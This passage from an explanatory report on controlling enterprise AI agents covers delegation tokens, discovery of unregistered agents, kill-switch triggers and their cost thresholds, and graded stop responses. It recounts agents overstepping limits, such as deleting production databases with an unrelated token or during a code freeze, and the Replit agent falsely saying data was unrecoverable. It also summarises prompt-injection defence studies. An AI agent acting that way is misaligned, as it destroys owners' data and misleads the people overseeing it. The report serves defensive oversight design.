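The invoice agent therefore needs a directory entry that gives it a permanent name, a workload identity for short-lived access to the company's own systems, and a payment key from the bank that no other program uses. The sub-agent needs its own separate credentials too. If it shares the invoice agent's certificate, the company cannot stop it from changing bank details without also cutting off the invoice agent's access to the mailbox.

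### Acting on behalf of a person

An agent sometimes works with its own permissions and sometimes with those of the person making a request. The invoice agent processes the shared mailbox overnight, when no one is signed in. During the day, a clerk might ask it to update a supplier's address, which the clerk is allowed to do. The simplest way to allow this is to give the agent the clerk's token. The database then records the change as the clerk's own work, and South calls the result a black hole for accountability.

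On-behalf-of delegation identifies the user and the agent separately. A clerk, for example, signs in to an application and receives a token. The agent sends that token to the company's identity service with proof of its own identity. The service checks both and issues a new token that names the clerk in one field, usually called *sub*, and the agent in another, usually called *act*. In Okta's version, the agent gets only the permissions that it and the clerk both have, so a junior clerk cannot use it to approve a payment that the clerk could not approve alone. In Entra, an agent's blueprint cannot open the sign-in page itself and has to receive the user's token from another application, according to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*. The user must also consent.

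If the invoice agent passes the task to a sub-agent, the *act* field can hold a chain. Okta's sample tokens list the most recent agent first, then the agent that called it, then the application where the person made the request. If the sub-agent changed a supplier record, the record would list the sub-agent, the invoice agent, the application and the clerk.

When each of the invoice agent's requests names both the agent and the clerk it is acting for, the database can reject all of them while clerks continue to edit records themselves. If a thief steals one clerk's login, the company can block everything the agent does for that clerk without interrupting its other work. A limit on bank-detail changes can also apply only to the agent's changes, so a clerk who corrects four suppliers' details by hand does not trigger it.

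All of this works only if the receiving service reads and records the second name, and many may not. Microsoft states that its own activity logs for Graph, its interface to company data, do not distinguish agents from other identities. The logs show an ordinary agent identity as an application and an agent's user account as a user. To tell an agent from a person, investigators have to match these entries with Entra's sign-in logs. An automatic rule that uses only the activity logs could miss an agent or classify it as an employee.

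Delegation is also awkward for agents that serve a team. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent working for several people with different permissions in one shared conversation. If three clerks give the invoice agent instructions in the same chat channel, the *sub* field can name only one of them. The register should therefore list both the access the clerks delegate to the agent and the access it has through its own credentials. Withdrawing the clerks' consent stops the work the agent does for them, but its overnight work continues on its own credentials.

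### Finding agents that nobody registered

Unregistered agents often begin as a convenience. *AI Agent Sprawl* (Dimopoulos, 2026) describes how an employee connects an AI tool to company email or customer records using their own permissions. The tool receives a token that can last until somebody revokes it. The employee then schedules the tool to run unattended, and other teams copy it. Dimopoulos is head of information security at Entrust, which sells identity products, but these steps require no unusual skill or bad intent.

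Companies can search four kinds of records for such agents:

- **Network records** show which machines contact model developers' servers. They miss agents inside a vendor's software, whose traffic never crosses the company's network, and agents whose model runs on the same machine. Encryption also makes it hard to tell an agent from an employee asking a chatbot a question.
- **Endpoint records** list the programs on company laptops and servers, so they can reveal a locally installed harness. They miss agents on personal computers and in outside cloud services.
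- **Cloud records** list the containers, scheduled jobs and service accounts in the company's cloud. Okta describes teams that run agents there without registering them with the company's identity provider, and these records can expose them. They don't cover a cloud account that an employee opened privately.
- **Login records** show sign-ins and the permissions that employees have granted to applications. They miss a key that the bank issued directly, and they show an agent with a borrowed login as the person who lent it.

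Login records can also contain identifiers that cannot be traced to an owner. South describes how the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has allowed any program to register itself and receive credentials with no link to an accountable person or organisation. The company could block such an identifier but would not know what would stop working as a result.

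Vendors are building central lists of agents. Microsoft has merged Entra's agent registry into Agent 365 and describes the result as one place to discover and manage all agents. But South found that identity systems from different vendors still worked together poorly, so a company that uses several vendors should expect several partial lists.

Comparing the lists is more useful than merging them. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking for disagreements between the code that creates agents, the systems that run them and the credentials that services have issued. A running program with a credential that appears in no code is a much larger problem than code that nobody has deployed, which is harmless for now. They have built a software library that makes this comparison but have not yet added it to their running system, so how well it works in practice is unknown.

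A good start for the accounts department would be to ask the bank, the mail provider and the database administrator for every active credential and check each one against the register. This finds agents by what they have access to, wherever they run. If the bank reports two payment keys and the register lists one, somebody should explain the second key the same day or have the bank suspend it.

The comparison will not find an agent that uses a person's login. Agents that operate a web browser are especially hard to spot because they click the same buttons as the employee, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. Some can be detected by their speed, for example when an account edits five supplier records a second. If an agent works at a clerk's pace, the company may find it only by asking the clerk, who is more likely to answer honestly if the company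 responds by registering the agent and giving it its own account.

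## Choosing triggers and deciding which may act without a person

Once an agent is in the register, software can look up which credentials to cancel to stop it. The company still has to define each trigger as a condition that software can check, and decide whether the software should then stop the agent automatically or alert a person and wait.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example for the invoice agent | Delay | Typical false stop | Typical miss |
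|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A payment above $10,000, or a call to a forbidden tool | None, if the gateway checks the call first | A genuine invoice for $12,000 | A thief who asks for $9,900 |
| Compliance event | The owner leaves, or the agent's yearly approval or security certification expires | Minutes to a day, depending on how often systems exchange records | Someone renewed the approval but forgot to record it | An owner who changed departments and no longer looks after the agent |
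| Statistical anomaly | Far more bank-detail changes than usual | The time needed to collect enough actions to compare | A year-end clean-up | One stolen payment a week |
| Another model's verdict | A second model judges that a new account number looks fraudulent | The model's response time, often a few seconds | A supplier that really did change banks | A forged email that misleads both models |

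Fixed rules are the easiest to predict, because the same call always gets the same result. However, a limit restricts only the quantity it measures. With a limit of $10,000 per payment, the invoice agent could still send a thief fifty payments of $9,900, or $495,000 in all. The company therefore also needs a daily spending cap that includes queued payments. If the cap counted only completed payments, the agent could queue any amount before the bank's evening batch.

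Compliance events come from records outside the agent, such as the personnel system. Software can confirm that such an event happened, but the event is weak evidence that the agent is doing harm. An agent whose owner left on Friday will probably do the same work on Monday as the week before. The company knows the dates of many of these events in advance. For example, software can warn the owner a month before an approval expires, so that an automatic stop on the expiry date does not come as a surprise. A sudden dismissal gives no such warning, and if the personnel system sends out changes once a night, the agent may run for most of a day without an owner.

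An anomaly detector compares an agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour. A new agent has no past behaviour to compare, and misuse that has gone on since an agent's first week will look normal. The comparison also takes time, and the invoice agent can make 300 writes before a one-minute comparison is complete. A shorter period allows a faster reaction but contains fewer actions, so chance variation sets off more alarms.

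Legitimate batches of work often cause more false stops than chance does. If the invoice agent changed one supplier's bank details an hour on average, at random times, a limit of three changes a minute would be exceeded by coincidence less than once a century. Real changes arrive in batches, because a supplier merges with another or a clerk works through a backlog, so most false stops will come from these batches. The head of accounts often knows about them beforehand.

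A second model can recognise problems that are hard to express as a number, such as a request for a new account number that doesn't fit the supplier's contract. But if it reads the same forged email as the invoice agent, the same text may mislead it. The company can reduce this risk by showing the second model only the proposed change and the company's own records. The second model may also give different answers on the same case. If each verdict takes two seconds and the gateway doesn't hold the calls, the agent makes ten more writes before the first verdict arrives. Holding every call would slow the agent down considerably, so it makes sense to use the second model only for calls that can do serious harm.

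### Three incidents and the time available to stop them

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

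Crane writes that the deletion took 9 seconds and a single call. He alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings.

An alert to a person would have come too late. An anomaly detector that counts actions per minute would also have failed, because there was only one action to count. A fixed rule against deleting live data could have prevented the loss, but only Railway could have enforced it, because the agent contacted Railway directly and a gateway at PocketOS would never have received the call.

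Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that its programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it, although its website allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds of token but admits that the process for creating one steered users towards the broadest. Railway recovered the data, two days after the deletion according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*.

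In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building software by chatting with a model, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an application with the agent for nine days. According to SaaStr, the lost data included 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing.

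Nobody has published a clock time for the deletion, and Lemkin apparently wasn't watching. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes a post in which he suspects it happened between two of his sessions. SaaStr reports that he had already given eleven warnings in capital letters, in effect ordering a stop, but these were text for the model to read and didn't remove the agent's access to the database. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which the company later recovered. Replit responded by giving each application separate test and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default.

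A person was present in the third case. On 26 February 2026, an engineer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a website, as he describes under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. The engineer saw it creating far too many resources and stopped it. While cleaning up the duplicates, the agent unpacked an old copy of the file, which listed the live systems of his online course platform. It then wrote that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command. That sounded reasonable to him, so he let it continue, and at about 11 p.m. the command deleted the platform and its database. Amazon's support staff restored the data about 24 hours later.

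Human approval helps only if the person approving can see what the action will do. The engineer blames himself and now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands by hand.

These three cases show how little time there can be to stop an agent, though they can't show how often such losses occur, and all the agents were building or maintaining software. If one call can destroy a database, the check has to come before the call. There is more time to catch the invoice agent's ordinary mistakes, because payments wait in a queue and a thief needs many changed account numbers to collect a large sum.

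### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. The invoice agent alone would make 432,000 writes in a day at full speed, so this isn't an extreme number. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises

20 × 95% = 19 true alarms, and

999,980 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

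Only 19 of about 1,019 alarms are true, or 1.9%. This is the base-rate problem. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the alarms. In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, the probability *p* that an alarm is true is

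*p* = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same detector classifies 99.9% of all actions correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise "99.9% accuracy". A buyer should instead ask what fraction of its alarms are true, and at what base rate the vendor measured that fraction.

Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if a detector caught all 20, only 2% of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would leave about 10 false alarms a day, and 66% of alarms would then be true.

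A company can also raise the share of alarms that are true by watching fewer actions. Suppose that 2,000 of the million actions change suppliers' bank details and that all 20 harmful ones are among them. If the company applies the same detector only to those changes, it gets 19 true alarms and about 2 false ones, so about 90% are true. But the detector will miss any attack that doesn't involve bank details.

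The example treats each action as a separate event. In practice, the 20 harmful actions might all follow from one forged email, and catching the first would then prevent the rest. But they would probably resemble one another, so a detector that missed the first might miss all 20. False alarms also cluster. For example, a clean-up of supplier records might cause hundreds in an hour.

### The threshold for stopping without a person

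Whether 1.9% is good enough depends on what the mistakes cost. Software can use the same kind of threshold as a clerk, with *L*, the loss while a person decides, in place of *H*. *C* is still the cost of a false stop, and *p* is now the probability of a real breach, meaning one for which a well-informed person would stop the agent. If the breach is real, the company bears the disruption of a stop either way, because the person will eventually order one:

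| | Breach is real | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | *C* | *C* |
| Wait for a person | *L* + *C* | 0 |

Stopping at once always costs *C*, while waiting costs *p* × (*L* + *C*) on average. The software should therefore stop the agent without waiting when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a false stop costs $500 and waiting for a person would cost $50,000, the threshold for an automatic stop is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. An alarm with a 1.9% chance of being true justifies an automatic stop. If a false stop costs $2,000 and waiting costs only $200, the threshold is 2,000 / 2,200, or about 91%, and the same alarm should go to a person.

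*L* depends heavily on how long the person takes to respond. Suppose a misled invoice agent loses the company $5,000 a minute, so a ten-minute wait costs $50,000. During office hours, a clerk at the next desk might respond within a minute, which reduces *L* to $5,000 and raises the threshold to about 9%. An alarm that is true 1.9% of the time falls below that threshold. At night, the person on call might need an hour, which increases *L* to $300,000 and lowers the threshold to about 0.2%. The company could reasonably have the same trigger alert the clerk during office hours and stop the agent automatically at night.

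Companies can easily underestimate both *L* and *C*. *L* includes harm to outsiders, who may sue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *C* includes the disruption of everything that depends on the suspended account. In May 2026, Google suspended several accounts, including one belonging to Railway. Backlist's *Railway outage postmortem* (2026) reproduces a post by Railway's chief executive, who says the suspension took down the system that controls Railway's network. Railway had spread its systems over several data centres, but it still depended on a single account.

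The threshold also depends on a stop being instant and complete, although the agent may go on acting while services process the order, and a stop saves nothing if the damage is already done. It depends on the person deciding correctly, too, which the engineer with the Terraform command did not do. Because the formula compares averages, a company that a single $2 million theft would bankrupt should accept more false stops than the formula suggests.

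### Why a thousand false stops a day can be unworkable

If a false stop costs $500 and waiting for a person to act on a true alarm costs $50,000, the 1,000 false stops cost $500,000 a day and the 19 true ones save $950,000. Automatic stops therefore seem to leave the company $450,000 a day better off than sending every alarm to a person.

About 1,019 stops a day means one every 85 seconds. If someone needs ten minutes to check and restart an agent, the checks take 170 hours a day, or full-time work for 21 people. If all the alarms concern one agent, it barely runs, because the next stop comes long before anyone has finished checking the last. If the alarms are spread evenly across 50 agents, each is off for more than three hours a day.

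The formula leaves this out because it is applied to one stop at a time and uses the same cost for every false stop. The first false stop of the day might delay an invoice by ten minutes. By the hundredth, suppliers are complaining and clerks are paying invoices by hand. The people checking stops will also become careless. After 50 false stops in a row, many would restart the next agent without looking, so true stops would save much less than $50,000 each.

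If the alarms went to people, reading them would take the same 170 hours, and *L* would grow because a real breach would wait behind hundreds of harmless alarms. The company has to reduce the number of alarms first, for example by limiting the detector to bank-detail changes. Requiring a second signal also helps. If a second detector caught 95% of the remaining harmful actions and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 18 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a year-end clean-up might set off both.

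The company should therefore set a limit on false stops as well as a cost threshold. If the accounts department can cope with two false stops a week, a trigger that causes ten should only alert a person until someone improves it, even when the formula supports an automatic stop. The company could also give that trigger a milder response than stopping the agent completely.

### Knight Capital and the rules for algorithmic trading

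Financial firms faced fast automated mistakes well before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

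Knight had installed new code on its order router, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained an old function that split a customer's order into smaller ones. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signaled to this function that the order was complete, so when the market opened, the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

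Before the market opened, a Knight system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits for each account and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, which made the problem hard to trace. A shared service account would likewise make it hard to trace a change back to the invoice agent.

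That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had this kind of control in one trading group, where it automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their limits.

Staff tried to repair the system while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began using the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

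The cost comparison would have strongly favoured an automatic stop. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute discussion would have cost about $100 million. Even if needlessly disconnecting the router had cost $1 million, an automatic stop would have been justified if the chance of a real fault was above about 1%.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. It added controls against that mistake but didn't consider more broadly how to prevent faulty orders. A limit on the firm's total position would have worked whatever the cause. For the same reason, the invoice agent needs a cap on total payments as well as rules against the kinds of fraud the company has already seen.

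US regulators already required such a limit before the accident. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, makes brokers with direct access to the market block orders before they reach it if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, are clearly wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A gateway likewise screens an agent's tool calls before they run. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

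EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm sent each order. The kill function can't undo completed trades, so firms still need limits that block bad orders in advance. An accounts department could combine the same two controls, using a cap that the gateway enforces before each payment and a way to withdraw every payment the agent has queued at the bank.

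### Automatic containment of compromised accounts

Companies already let software suspend accounts without asking anyone. The automatic attack disruption feature in Microsoft's security product Defender looks for signs of an attack in progress. Microsoft says the feature's "disable user" action automatically suspends a compromised account. The feature can also cut a suspicious device off from the network.

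The argument for letting the feature act without a person is the same as for agents, that a person may respond too late. Microsoft estimates that once attackers start deploying ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, a security analyst has less than 20 minutes to respond effectively. Cyber Security News reports that the feature halts ransomware attacks in an average of three minutes. Both figures appear to come from Microsoft, which sells the feature, and neither measures how many innocent accounts it suspends.

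In slides on the feature, Partyka (2024) advertises "99%+ confidence", another vendor figure. If this means that more than 99% of suspensions are correct, the feature easily clears even a 91% threshold. If it means that the detector classifies more than 99% of activity correctly, most suspensions could still be false, as in the base-rate example. The slides give one example of how the product could reach high confidence. The product combines a risky sign-in with a network connection to the same address, so that one odd signal isn't enough.

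Three minutes is a quick response to ransomware, but the invoice agent could make 900 writes in that time, and PocketOS lost its database in 9 seconds. The feature may also fail to recognise a misled agent. An invoice agent that acts on a forged email signs in from its usual machine with its own valid credentials, so little about the account looks compromised. The company needs triggers that check what the agent does after it signs in.

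Microsoft's precautions are still worth copying. Microsoft says it first runs each detector in audit mode, where the detector logs the actions it would have taken without taking them, and then releases it gradually. The customer's security team can undo any automatic action and exclude particular accounts from the feature.

Attackers may try to trigger automatic stops. *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (CSO Online, May 2026) reported that researchers at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had found that under certain conditions an attacker could use the new isolation function to disable all of a company's user accounts. A competitor or extortionist who knew the invoice agent's limits could send emails designed to trigger a stop every morning. The accounts that staff need to restart agents should therefore be among the exclusions and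 have strong protection of their own.

### Assigning the invoice agent's triggers

The security team and the head of accounts can now go through the invoice agent's triggers and estimate the three quantities for each. The figures below are invented, but the company's own list could look similar:

| Trigger | Chance of a real breach | *C* | *L* | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a forbidden tool | 20% | $500 | $40,000 | 1.2% | Software |
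| More than three bank-detail changes in a minute | 10% | $500 | $40,000 | 1.2% | Software |
| A legally required approval has expired | 99% | $2,000 | $200 | 91% | Software |
| The owner has left the company | 5% | $2,000 | $200 | 91% | The deputy |
| A second model doubts a payment in tonight's batch | 5% | $500 | $100 | 83% | A clerk |

The two compliance events have the same consequences but need different responses. If the law forbids running the agent without an approval, anyone who reviewed the case would stop it, so the software may as well do so. If the owner has left, the deputy will usually take over and let the agent continue, so the software can send an alert instead of stopping it. The alert should have a deadline, because otherwise the agent could run for months with nobody responsible for it. If no one has accepted ownership after five working days, the software can suspend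 the agent.

The doubtful payment can wait for a clerk because it stays in the queue until the evening. If the bank sent payments instantly, *L* would be the whole amount. For a $9,000 payment, the threshold would then fall to about 5%, roughly the chance of a real breach. The company would do better to hold that one payment than to stop the agent.

A company can measure some of these quantities by running each trigger in audit mode. The owner reviews every stop the trigger would have caused and notes whether it would have been right. This gives a good estimate of how often false stops occur but a poor one of how many breaches the trigger would catch, because a single agent may go a year without a breach.

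Ruling out rare errors also takes many observations. If a trigger raises no false alarms in *n* harmless actions, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, assuming the actions are independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm. The invoice agent would need a month to perform that many at an ordinary pace of 10,000 writes a day.

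A month-long trial in spring would miss the year-end clean-up, so the limit on bank-detail changes could pass the trial and still stop the agent in December. The head of accounts and the security team can agree to raise the limit for the afternoon of the clean-up, and the gateway should automatically restore the normal limit that evening.

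## Choosing how much to stop

When the invoice agent exceeds its limit on bank-detail changes, a gateway can refuse the single call, cut off the tool, or shut the agent down. Milder responses cause less disruption when the alarm is false, for example because someone forgot to raise the limit for the year-end clean-up, but they leave a faulty agent more room to do harm. The company therefore has to choose a response for each trigger.

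### Eight degrees of response

| Response | What it prevents | What it interrupts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | That call | One step of one task | Approve the call and let the agent retry |
| Slow the agent | Most harm that builds up over many calls | Nothing completely, but a backlog grows | Lift the limit |
| Remove one tool | Every call to that tool | Tasks that need the tool | Restore the permission |
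| Make it read-only | Changes, payments and messages | Everything except reading and drafting | Restore the write permissions |
| Suspend it | Any new action by this agent | All its work | Restore its access and resume from the saved state |
| Isolate its host | Network traffic to and from that machine | Every program on the machine that needs the network | Inspect the machine and reconnect it |
| Terminate it | Anything more from that process | All its work, including anything the harness hadn't saved | Start a new process; unsaved work is lost |
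| Stop every agent of its kind | Harm from a fault or stolen secret that the agents share | The work of every department that uses them | Check and restart each agent |

Refusing single actions can prevent a lot of harm with little loss of useful work. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to check each tool call before it runs. In tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of tasks for agents under attack, the model cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while the agents' performance on legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 points. But some attacks still succeeded, and a forged email that misled an agent once may mislead it again. Repeated refusals should therefore lead to a broader response.

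Slowing the agent gives a person time to check what it is doing. If the gateway allows one write a minute, the invoice agent can make only 10 writes in the ten minutes a clerk might take to respond, instead of 3,000. A misled agent that loses $5,000 a minute at full speed would then lose about $167 instead of $50,000. A false alarm would cause very little disruption, because at the agent's ordinary pace of 10,000 writes a day, about 60 writes would pile up, and it could clear them in 12 seconds. However, slowing an agent doesn't help when one call does all the damage, as at PocketOS.

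Removing one tool may leave the agent with another that can do the rest of the harm. If the gateway responds to a few suspicious bank-detail changes by blocking only further changes, the agent can still pay the thief's new accounts. Making the agent read-only prevents both the changes and the payments, if the gateway also makes the sub-agent read-only. Read-only access is a poor response to a suspected leak, though, because a request that only reads can carry data out. For example, a web search for a supplier's account number sends that number to the search company.

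Isolating the host leaves the agent's process running, so investigators can still examine its memory. Terminating the process destroys that evidence. If they suspect an intruder has tampered with the machine, they should isolate it before terminating anything.

Stopping every agent of one kind makes sense only if they probably share the problem. Suppose the company has 50 similar agents and a needless stop costs $500 per agent, or $25,000 for all of them. If only one of them could be faulty and waiting would cost $40,000, stopping all 50 is justified only when the probability of a fault exceeds 25,000 / 65,000, or about 38%. The threshold for stopping the suspect alone is 1.2%. If two agents exceed the same limit within minutes of each other, a shared cause becomes much more likely.

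### Finding the cheapest response

The comparison between stopping at once and waiting for a person extends to milder responses. Let *c* be the disruption that a response causes immediately, and *r* the further cost if the breach is real. If *p* is the chance that the breach is real, the expected cost of the response is

*c* + *p* × *r*.

For the limit on bank-detail changes, *p* was 10%, a needless stop cost $500 and waiting cost $40,000. Suppose making the agent read-only costs $100, because it can still read invoices and draft entries for clerks. If the breach is real, the company loses another $1,000 through a route that read-only access leaves open, and then pays $500 to suspend the agent.

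| Response | *c* | *r* | Expected cost when *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a clerk and wait | $0 | $40,500 | $4,050 |
| Make the agent read-only | $100 | $1,500 | $250 |
| Suspend the agent | $500 | $0 | $500 |

With these figures, read-only access is the cheapest response when *p* is between about 0.3% and 27%. Below that range, the company should only alert a clerk, and above it, the company should suspend the agent. Intermediate responses are therefore most useful for alarms that are probably false but too dangerous to ignore.

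### Abrupt and orderly stops

Engineers who design factory machines also have to decide how a stop should happen. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts immediately.
- **Category 1** uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

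Stopping a machine before cutting its power is sometimes safer. A motor that still has power can brake a heavy saw blade that might otherwise keep spinning long after the power is cut. The standard allows either category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, depending on the machine's risks. It doesn't allow category 2, which leaves the power on, because the machine could start moving again.

An AI agent's equivalent of power is its authority to act. In a category 0 stop, the gateway immediately refuses every call. In a category 1 stop, the agent gets no new tasks but can finish the change it is making before losing access. A category 2 stop leaves the agent's credentials valid while it waits, which suits planned maintenance but not a suspected theft.

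An abrupt halt can do more harm than an orderly one when an agent is partway through a set of related changes. Suppose two suppliers merge, and the invoice agent copies the unpaid invoices to the new supplier's record before closing the old one. If the agent stops between those steps, both records list the same invoices and a clerk may pay them twice.

The company can compare that risk with the harm the agent could do while finishing. Suppose an orderly stop takes two seconds, a misled agent loses $5,000 a minute, and there is a 10% chance that the agent is misled. The orderly stop then costs about $17 on average. If an abrupt halt has a 20% chance of leaving unfinished work that costs $200 to clean up, it costs $40 on average, so the orderly stop is better. But if the agent could send five instant payments of $9,000 each second, the orderly stop would cost $9,000 on average, and the gateway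 should stop the agent abruptly. The gateway can also combine the two by refusing new payments immediately while letting a half-made change to a supplier record finish.

The model must not control an orderly stop, because an attacker may have misled the model. The gateway should allow only calls that complete a change already begun, and refuse all calls once the two seconds are over. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) also treats a hard stop and a graceful pause as separate controls, and puts the kill switch outside the agent.

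The accounts department's choices could look like this:

| Trigger | Response | Abrupt or orderly |
|---|---|---|
| A payment is above $10,000, or a second model doubts it | Hold that payment for a clerk | The agent continues |
| The agent calls a forbidden tool | Refuse the call and make the agent read-only | Abrupt |
| The agent changes more than three suppliers' bank details in a minute | Make it and the sub-agent read-only | Abrupt for payments, orderly for supplier records |
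| The gateway refuses more than five calls in ten minutes | Suspend the agent | Abrupt |
| A legally required approval expires | Suspend the agent | Orderly |
| An unknown program appears in the agent's container | Isolate the container and revoke the agent's credentials | Abrupt |
| Someone steals the blueprint's secret | Stop every agent made from that blueprint | Abrupt |

People also need more than one kind of stop button. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the manual button as a last resort that typically causes a complete, global hard stop. A clerk worried about one payment should be able to hold it without stopping every agent in the company.

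### The business that depends on the agent

Stopping an agent also stops its useful work. NHIMG's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?* argues that a kill switch fails as a control when the business cannot tolerate the interruption. Tasks are dropped, approvals break and the organisation may miss its obligations to customers. The manual fallback may also be slower and less secure than the agent. For instance, clerks who have to pay 200 suppliers through the bank's website by five o'clock may not check each account number against the contract.

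Frequent stops also tempt staff to avoid the controls, as the security company Check Point has warned, according to the Finnish technology publication ETN. A clerk whose agent stops every Thursday might press an engineer to raise its limits, or run another agent under their own login, outside the register and the gateway. The company would then be less safe than if it had used a milder response. Even refusing single actions can be very disruptive if the filter is too strict. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of defences against planted instructions, reports that no attacks succeeded in 180 tests on one model with a filter called PIGuard, but the filter destroyed 42% of the model's useful work.

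This objection is a good reason to avoid broad and frequent stops, but a company that depends heavily on an agent still needs to be able to stop it. NHIMG itself recommends narrowing access in stages and keeping the agent's unfinished work separate from its permission to act, but it accepts that a sudden interruption is sometimes safer. Because some harm takes only seconds, software should go straight to the response the company chose for that trigger, without having to try milder ones first.

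The company can also look for signs of evasion. If another account starts making several edits a second to supplier records just after the invoice agent stops, someone has probably moved the work to that account. The security team should then close the loophole and find out why the stop was so disruptive.

### Redirecting an agent instead of stopping it

Check Point argues that companies should use a kill switch only as a last resort. As ETN reports, the company distinguishes between two threats. If an outside attacker has hijacked an agent, Check Point wants software to stop the agent immediately, because a person would be too slow. The second threat, which it considers much more common, is an agent that pursues its task too single-mindedly and, when blocked, may use a forbidden tool, delete files or take data from unauthorised sources. Here Check Point recommends "agentic steering", in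 which software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and tries to offer a safe alternative.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guard model that flags a proposed tool call and sends its objection back to the agent. The agent then either declines the task or proposes a revised call, which the guard model also checks. If the invoice agent tried to pay a supplier at a new account number, the gateway could refuse the payment and suggest asking a clerk to phone the supplier. Meanwhile, the agent could continue with other invoices.

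In Check Point's experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as effectively as blocking dangerous actions. The agents also completed their tasks almost as often as without any security mechanism. ETN notes that this was research, not a performance test of a commercial product, and gives no figures, sample size or model names. The size of the drop in completed tasks matters a great deal to a company with thousands of invoices a day. Check Point also sells security products, so it has an interest in the result.

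Independent research gives the idea better support. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Columbia University and the University at Buffalo that records an agent's activity in database tables and tracks how data moves between them. When a movement breaks a policy, the system gives the agent feedback specific to that policy and situation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed more tasks than they did with no defence. This result is stronger than the one ETN reports for Check Point, but it covers only the attacks in AgentDyn.

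An agent whose action is blocked might try another dangerous one. Airlock Digital, which also sells a steering product, claims that simply blocking an action can escalate risky behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026). Feedback may prevent this. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents revised their plans 31 times after receiving safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe call. With only 31 revisions, though, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

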